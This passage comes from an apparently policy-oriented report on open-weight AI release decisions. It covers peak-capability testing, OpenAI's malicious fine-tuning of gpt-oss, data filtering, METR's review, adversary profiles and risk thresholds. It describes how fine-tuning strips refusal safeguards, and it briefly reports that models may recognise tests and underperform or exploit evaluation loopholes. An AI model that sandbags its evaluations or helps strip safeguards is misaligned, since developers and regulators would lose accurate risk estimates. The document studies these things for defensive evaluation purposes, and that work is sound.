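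The attacks of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more with little extra effort. An adversary with the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could go much further.

Some researchers think an attacker may find the data harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly hazardous material might take rarer expertise. This would slow a small group more than a well-funded one, but nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

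The result also may not apply to the leading models. The experimental models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering. Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere, and reducing the hazardous biology data in gpt-oss's training apparently did little to limit the model.

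### When someone supplies the missing text

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A person could supply such text from a textbook or connect the model to a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from making good use of the abstracts, until the researchers also fine-tuned it. No combination of defences withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test.

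How much the weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model's help is probably limited. That seems right for questions whose answers appear in a paper's abstract. The researchers wrote their questions so that even a non-expert who had the abstract could answer them, so the test measured reading comprehension more than expertise.

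Troubleshooting a failed experiment is harder, because no single document may contain the answer. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging information in their own field, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one when both can search the same documents. They know of no direct test of this in large models, and it would be one of the most useful experiments to run.

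### Why filtering is harder for cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, since neither requires specialised facts. Casper and colleagues also report more durable results from filtering whole scientific or engineering domains than from filtering niche topics.

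Hacking ability is difficult to isolate by filtering training data. Much of it comes from reading code, understanding how networks function and working out why a program fails, and a model learns these skills from ordinary programming material. Removing all of that material would ruin the model as a programming assistant. A developer could remove a narrower set of documents, such as accounts of successful attacks, but a capable model might work out similar attacks from what remained.

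The same skills also serve defence, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much of the same work as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Biology has some of this overlap too. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out too much rather than too little, and a keyword such as "pathogen" catches plenty of ordinary medical writing. But a hospital or a bank can use a model that knows little virology much more easily than a software company can use one that knows little about code.

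### Credit for safeguards that last

The peak score already reflects safeguards that an adversary cannot remove, so the peak-capability rule needs no exception for effective data filtering. In the invented example from earlier, a model scored 47 after fine-tuning and with a web browser, against a threshold of 45. Suppose the developer retrains it on filtered text, and an adversary with the same budget can now raise its score only to 39. The model then passes if the margin of safety is less than 6 points.

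The tests still have to include everything the adversary could do. If the filtered model scores 39 after fine-tuning but 46 after fine-tuning with a collection of relevant papers, its peak is 46 and the developer should keep the weights private. The combined attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments therefore matters most, because testing the attacks one at a time would have made the filter look more protective than it was.

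Refusal training barely lowers the peak because, on present evidence, an adversary can undo it with a tiny fraction of the stated budget. A developer following the rule therefore has a reason to spend money on lasting protections. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified models, developers may be tempted to improve their results with superficial safeguards. Tse and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, in which a developer trains hazardous capabilities into separate modules and leaves those modules out of the published weights. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

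### Users who never remove safeguards

One objection is that focusing on determined adversaries ignores the many people who run a model as published. If a refusal stops some of them from doing harm, total misuse falls, even if an expert could have removed the refusal in an afternoon. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for filters published alongside the weights, which they think still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated people. The tests with weakened attacks partly support this, since a defence that fails against an expert may survive careless or half-hearted fine-tuning.

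The argument for crediting safeguards is strongest when many people each cause a small share of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with fraud, and 900 give up when it refuses. If each would have stolen about the same amount, the refusals would prevent 90% of the losses.

For a biological weapon, the same 90% could mean very little. An attacker would need to find materials and keep going through months of failed laboratory work. Someone that persistent is unlikely to give up because the first model refuses, when another person has already posted an altered copy. The 100 people who look for that copy may include nearly everyone who would have carried out an attack. A refusal might still deter someone acting on impulse, or delay an attacker long enough for the police to notice, so the safeguards probably have some benefit. But the share of all users who leave them on is a poor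 measure of that benefit.

It is also hard to find out how many malicious users choose altered copies. Tse and colleagues give no usage figures to support the claim about deterrence, and Casper and colleagues note that real-world use of open-weight models is difficult to track.

Even with good figures, the objection would be a stronger argument for publishing safeguards than for counting them when deciding on release. If a developer is going to publish a model anyway, adding refusals and a filter is better than leaving them out. But a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must choose between publishing it with safeguards and keeping the weights private. A safeguard that stops 90% of attackers still lets through the other 10%, who could not have used the weights at all if they had stayed private.

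## How peak capability is measured

A developer that wants to apply the peak-capability rule has to estimate Peak(*M*, *B*) while the weights are still private. The work has six steps:

1. Choose an adversary and a budget, which together determine the modifications to try.
2. Make a helpful-only version of the model, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.
3. Train that version further in the risk area, using data the adversary could collect.
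4. Connect it to tools the adversary would have, such as a web browser.
5. Test the versions on tasks that played no part in their training.
6. Compare the scores with those of human experts and other models.

Most testing mistakes make a model look safer than it is, because testers who skip a technique never see the score it would have produced. Leaked answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it may score well without having the ability if it has already seen the test questions or can find the solutions online.

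OpenAI went through these steps before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and called the training involved malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

### The assumed adversary and the helpful-only version

Wallace and colleagues gave their adversary not only skills and a seven-figure computing budget but also good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this training, they expected gains in particular areas rather than a jump in general ability.

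The researchers fine-tuned the model for biology and for cybersecurity. They left out AI research, the third area OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. Their figures differ slightly from those in OpenAI's model card because they tested a nearly finished version of the model, while the card reports results for the released version.

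Another round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, produced the helpful-only version. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark. Testing this version separately helps show how much of the final score comes from removing refusals and how much from new ability.

### The biology tests

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer questions using a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. The training data combined public question sets with OpenAI's own material. In early trials the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team added synthetic exercises on that skill.

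They compared the result with o3, OpenAI's hosted model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their results with the expert scores in the model card. A consensus score is what the experts get when their most common answer counts as the group's answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
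|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the experts; no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone outside the field | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores; comparable to Kimi K2 |
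| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both expert scores; slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failed experiments that follow unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts; clearly better than the three open-weight models |

The largest change was on the Gryphon questions, which the version prepared for release had refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, and less to the specialised biology training. An adversary could probably have achieved much of this improvement with far less than a million dollars.

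OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, to approximate what a patient user might get from the hosted service by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests, covering knowledge needed to handle certain pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and expertise that only a few biologists have. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, the virology test used only the 101 questions that don't need them. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also had people test the model by hand and judged it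 less reliable than o3 overall, with less depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI made that comparison itself and found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Two further biology experiments found no effect. In one, several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer counted. Majority voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it did not raise the scores, regardless of the number of copies.

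The other concerned the training data. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. To see whether this had made the model worse at biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. They first trained out o4-mini's refusals, as they had with gpt-oss. The two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction brought no easy safety benefit, and that an adversary may not gain much quickly by restoring the missing data. This is weaker evidence than the *Deep Ignorance* experiments described earlier, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, and about half of the data in the reduced datasets remained.

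### The cybersecurity tests

For the cybersecurity version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at secondary-school and university level, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked a list of sites that published solutions, and they saw no cheating.

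The training made almost no difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the measurement uncertainty. In OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned version is three points behind o3. On the five simulated networks of the cyber range, every model scored zero without hints, and the model card reports that hints did not help either. The researchers had no human results for comparison, but they expected a professional could get through all five networks.

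The methods that had helped in biology could not help much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

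The researchers also tried training the model to imitate successful solutions from a stronger model, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To see what more attempts would do, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

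pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *k* is the number of attempts, and *α* reflects how far the attempts fail for the same reasons. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving a challenge within 12 attempts. If *α* is 0.5, that chance falls to 31%, and to 65% with 100 attempts, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again.

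gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching public source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on someone else's live network would probably attract attention. The right number of attempts to measure, *k*, depends on the attack, so a developer that reports results for a single value of *k* is making an assumption about the attacker.

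### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss were below High in both areas. Wallace and colleagues did not decide whether gpt-oss was safe to release.

OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. That reasoning depends on the earlier judgement being right, and in biology the margin was small. Less than a month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and fine-tuned gpt-oss had beaten the experts on some of the tests. According to OpenAI's model card, it still fell short of High because it was not good enough at complex laboratory troubleshooting and could not read images, which limits its use in the lab.

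Wallace and colleagues also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but would not advance them significantly. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competing models. Fine-tuning those too would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion. However, the study did not measure how dangerous the other three models could become, so anyone applying the peak-capability rule to them would have to fine-tune and test them first.

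Other uncertainties could affect the result in either direction. The margins of error on some tests were several percentage points wide, and most of the tests were only proxies. The researchers also share Raman and colleagues' concern that small increases could add up over a series of releases.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method, including METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

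OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. For its review, METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether to publish the weights, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities.

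METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published procedures. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests that OpenAI used at the time, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model reached High. METR found that OpenAI had:

- corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores
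- added training data that resembled the test
- published results for larger numbers of attempts
- set out its assumptions about the adversary
- separated refusals from genuine failures.

METR counted all five of these urgent recommendations as carried out. It counted the sixth, to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology beforehand, but it did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI estimated the model's peak, but cannot check its comparison of that peak with *T*. The published expert scores are also not entirely clear, because the paper describes the 54% mark on ProtocolQA as the experts' 80th percentile, while the model card calls it their consensus score.

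According to METR, OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, although METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more capability but only two of its six for further tests. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers. It declined a recommendation to let the model pick the best of several attempts throughout the tests, because it expected little further gain.

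### Why a measured peak is a lower bound

Suppose the testers build *n* versions of a model, all within the adversary's budget. Leaving aside errors in measurement, the highest score they find obeys this inequality:

max(score₁, …, scoreₙ) ≤ Peak(*M*, *B*)

An adversary could make versions of the model that the testers never tried. Noise also makes peak capability harder to measure, because the highest of many uncertain results is partly luck.

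The literature is inconsistent about whether test results are upper or lower bounds on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". OpenAI's model card describes the biology tests as a probe of the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns in the cybersecurity section that the results are probably lower bounds. OpenAI's results are an upper estimate only in the sense that its tools and data were better than a novice's, and they cannot establish the maximum capability that someone could get from the weights.

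Wallace and colleagues list several limitations that may have lowered their scores. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools and organise its work, were simple. In other studies, scaffolds that tracked progress and passed subtasks to further copies of the model had improved results. Such a scaffold might help in cybersecurity, where the model lost track of time and gave up early. They also did not retrain gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, or combine it with other models.

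Evidence from other models suggests that the shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calls it the "elicitation gap". It cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on certain autonomous tasks, the elicitation method made a much bigger difference than the model version. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeeded more often at cybersecurity tasks when they could generate more text while working. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang takes this to mean that earlier tests with low limits on text had underestimated what attackers could do.

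*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also studied the effect of larger inference compute allowances. It used a deliberately simple method in which the model could generate more and submit answers repeatedly, and its working notes were condensed when they grew too long. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used only one type of scaffold and no elaborate search strategies.

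Extra effort did not always help in the gpt-oss experiments, where majority voting added nothing in biology and specialised training added little in cybersecurity. The shortfall seems to vary with the task, the model and the method, so none of these studies gives a general figure for the margin *m*.

A model may also perform worse because it is being tested. Tse and colleagues, drawing on Bengio and colleagues, report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Removing refusals would not necessarily fix this, because a model can give a poor answer without refusing. Training that rewards correct answers should make underperformance less likely, at least on similar tasks, which is another reason to fine-tune before testing.

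These problems matter most when a score is close to the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that month that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger's point is a good reason to delay releasing a model that scores just below the threshold. It seems too strong as practical advice for a model that scores far below the threshold on every test, since a small error in the estimate would not change the decision.

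### Testing later releases

A test result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer makes a significant change to the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. With open weights, though, other people may build new tools after the release, when the developer can no longer withhold the model.

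Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their example of a careful release is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which helped write their framework. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In describing this release, Tse and colleagues do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model for harm. Without such fine-tuning, even extended testing may reveal little about the model's peak capability.

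### Which adversary to assume

Developers disagree about which adversary to assume when testing, and many say little about it. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. For cyberattacks, the AI company Magic assumes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an adversary for either risk. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have largely not disclosed which adversaries they assume.

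Microsoft's policy states the general principle that the effort put into elicitation should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores such policies, gives credit for this link but says the policy should specify those resources and how much computing the fine-tuning involves. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the testers did enough.

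Zhang proposes describing every adversary by the same six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. One of his examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, several months to spare and less than $1,000. Because this person needs little basic instruction in biology, testers should find out whether the model helps trained biologists plan and organise a project, rather than whether it can teach a beginner.

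The choice of participants matters in such tests. In a trial from March 2026, novices with access to leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. A developer could not tell from that result how much the same models help someone with a doctorate.

Zhang's figures could suggest that OpenAI assumed an adversary with too much money. He puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. One exception is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent roughly $69 million, also in 2026 dollars, on its sarin programme.

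The budgets of past attackers are also a poor guide because the budget should match whoever is likely to alter a model and share it. Zhang's profiles describe a single actor, so a developer of open-weight models would do better to write two, one for the person who alters the model and one for the person who uses it. OpenAI's study comes close because it assumes a sophisticated group does the fine-tuning, while the High threshold for biology refers to help for novices.

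The person who alters the model may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case if the company had more resources than the stated adversary, but the source of the money seems irrelevant to someone who downloads the result. The retraining budget still needs an upper limit. A reasonable limit is the point where the company would save little by starting from the published model instead of training its own.

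Some developers may object to a common way of describing adversaries because they worry about different threats. Zhang replies that they would not have to agree, and that a common description would make their disagreements visible. Without one, two companies may appear to have measured the same risk when one assumed an amateur and the other a professional team. He wants developers to record the adversary they assume before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

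The timing matters because the choice of adversary can decide the outcome. In the invented example with a threshold of 45, the model scored 38 after its refusals were removed and 47 after further training with a web browser. A developer that had seen both scores could justify publishing the weights by declaring that its adversary could remove refusals but could not afford the training.

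## Where to set the threshold

Two developers who assume the same adversary and get the same peak score on the same tests can still disagree about whether to publish the weights. One compares the score with a fixed level of danger, while the other considers marginal risk and objects only if the release would add much to what existing models and tools make possible.

### Fixed levels and moving baselines

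The peak-capability rule uses a fixed standard, the threshold *T*. A developer that decides by marginal risk uses a different formula:

Release the weights only if Peak(*M*, *B*) − *A* + *m* < *D*

Here *A* is the score the same adversary could already reach without the new model, and *D* is the largest increase over that baseline that the developer will accept.

The marginal approach has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be judged by how much they add to existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also calls the approach generally sensible. Absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data. GovAI points out that a comparison can be informative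 even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities.

However, the baseline needs a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI systems, such as 2023 technology, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

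With a pre-AI baseline, the two formulas amount to the same rule. If *A* stays at 10 and the developer accepts an increase of 35, no model may ever score above 45. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology works this way, because it measures help against the tools available in 2021. The dispute is therefore over whether the baseline should rise as other companies release models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards this question as open. It says a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a moving one may lead to "risk creep".

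### The argument for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the marginal approach. It starts from a disagreement about biology. An open-weight language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. Two studies available at the time had found that language models did not significantly improve access to what an attacker would need to know, and information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. Showing that a model can help with something harmful therefore does not show that publishing it makes the harm more likely.

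To close that gap, Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who assesses a threat to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
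6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier misuse studies, each on a different threat, against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open-weight models increase the risk to society, but they do not conclude that the six were wrong.

They also worked through two threats themselves, with very different results:

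| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use photo editors and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| What open-weight models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Large numbers of images, and models tuned to depict a specific person |
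| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The second case shows that marginal analysis does not always favour release. The first now looks weaker. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between them, though they expected the risk to change as models improved. By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was recording some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. A developer that publishes weights based on an estimate of marginal risk cannot take them back if it later revises the estimate.

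Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the six steps as a complete way to decide on release. The steps do not include weighing benefits against risks or estimating what is lost by withholding a model, and they cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing publication with a hosted release of the same model, without assuming that the host's safeguards work. That comparison is useful because a developer that keeps the weights private will usually still offer the model as a service.

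### How small increases add up

A developer that measures each release against the last one can approve a long series of small increases. Suppose the standard allows each new open-weight model to pose up to 5% more risk than the most dangerous one already available, and that ten releases in a row use the whole allowance. Starting from a risk of 100:

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

The risk has gone up by 63%, although every release met the standard. If the developers had all measured from the original baseline and allowed a total increase of 25%, the fifth release would have failed, at about 128. The result is the same however long the series takes. Five companies each publishing two models a year would complete it in one year.

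This arithmetic produces the "slippery slope" that Raman and colleagues warn about, although their own threshold for biological and similar weapons also measures an increase over what the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals already provide. They reject the excuse that a risk already exists, because an unsolved problem does not justify building another model with just as little care about it.

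According to GovAI, some companies' safety policies instead allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The calculation is only an illustration, since a model that scores 5% higher on a test does not necessarily pose 5% more risk, and the risk from older models may fall as defences improve. At every step in the series, withholding a model achieves little because a nearly equal one is already public, so the series is hard to stop. A developer could address this by using both standards, with a limit *D* on what each release adds and a fixed ceiling *T* on the total. The ceiling is useful mainly because it keeps a developer from being the first to exceed it.

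Tse and colleagues share the worry about accumulation. They advise developers to review periodically whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The choice of baseline makes a large practical difference in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

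One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a website. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The other kind was the cyber range, such as "The Last Ones", in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on an imitation company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking ability.

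AISI did not set out to judge whether Z.AI should have published GLM-5.2. But its results show how much the answer would depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | What GLM-5.2 added in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools from before modern AI | Probably a great deal |
| The best open-weight model already public | Something: AISI found it the most capable in cybersecurity |
| The best closed model, ignoring its safeguards | Nothing: closed models were months ahead |
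| The help an attacker can get from closed models despite their safeguards | Unknown |

The last row is the most relevant to an attacker's choices and the hardest to fill in. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The third row is the easiest to fill in, but a developer that relied on it could publish almost anything. As long as open models trail closed ones, each new open model adds no risk by that standard, however dangerous both have become.

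Tse and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide how much testing a release needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. This saves effort while the best closed models are fairly harmless. Once those models have dangerous capabilities, an open-weight model well below them may have some too, and light testing could miss this.

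Price also affects how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. At advertised rates, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with little money might get more from a weaker model that can try about seventy times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since the testers just asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

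AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. Its estimate also covers only cybersecurity and does not predict how the gap will change. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but far worse than the leading American models. The difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, but it is a reason not to treat the gap of four to seven months as constant.

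For AISI, the gap matters because it gives network defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Holding back an open-weight model lengthens that period, but comparing test scores on the day of release would not show this.

### How much margin to leave

Any standard a developer chooses needs a margin for error. Raman and colleagues suggest stopping well short of human expert level, particularly for open-weight models, and give halfway as an example. They contrast this with Anthropic's use of expert level itself as a red line.

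The proposed limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depend on how testers measure the model's effect. If testers estimate an attacker's chance of success, or grade the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, the model is over the limit when it adds at least 25 percentage points. If they compare people with experts, the model is over the limit when it raises a non-expert at least halfway to expert level and by at least 10 points.

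Suppose novices with internet access score 20 on a test and experts score 60. The limit is then 40, halfway between the two scores, so a model that raises the novices' score to 38 passes and one that raises it to 42 fails. If novices already score 50 and experts score 64, the halfway point is 57. A rise of 7 points is too small to count, so the limit becomes 60.

Raman and colleagues include a minimum rise because a large enough study can detect a real but trivial effect, and they do not want to punish developers for measuring carefully. They would treat a small effect as a reason to test more.

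A study of a few dozen people also gives an uncertain result, and Raman and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. A developer can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. The usual 95% interval has this upper end:

upper end = average + 1.96 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if the developer repeated the study with different people. With an average uplift of 18 points and a standard error of 5, the upper end of the range, about two standard errors above the average, is about 28. The model passes a 25-point limit if judged by its average but fails if judged by the upper end. If the developer repeats the study with four times as many people and gets the same average, the standard error halves, the upper end falls to about 23, and the model passes by either measure.

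The stricter check makes developers much less likely to clear a model they should have blocked. If a model's true uplift is exactly at the 25-point threshold, the average will fall below the threshold about half the time, while the upper end of the interval will do so about one time in 40. The stricter check also encourages developers to run larger studies, because a small study produces a wide interval that may block a harmless model. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample whenever the interval includes the threshold.

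But a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part, so a developer still needs a separate margin *m* for fine-tuning methods that the testers never tried.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts on one of OpenAI's biology tests and fell between two expert scores on another. Raman and colleagues suggest a wide margin, and if OpenAI had applied their halfway line directly to those scores, it would probably have had to keep the weights private. But they proposed the line for uplift, and a model can do better on a test than it does at helping a novice.

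### Four factors and three zones

Tse and colleagues doubt that one capability score can settle the matter. Their framework has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer needs stronger safety measures. To decide how much margin to leave before those lines, they consider four factors:

- Deployment environment: where people use the model, for what, and under what oversight. Once the weights are public, someone can run the model in a hospital or on a private machine that no regulator knows about.
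- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm. This includes attackers, careless users and faults in the model. Publication gives every kind of attacker access at the same time.
- Enabling capability: the abilities that make a harmful scenario possible, especially any that attackers currently lack. For open weights, this means peak capability.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because DNA suppliers screen their orders or companies repair software quickly.

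The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and intend it as an overall judgement.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals or fine-tunes it for harm. The developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with additional measures, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

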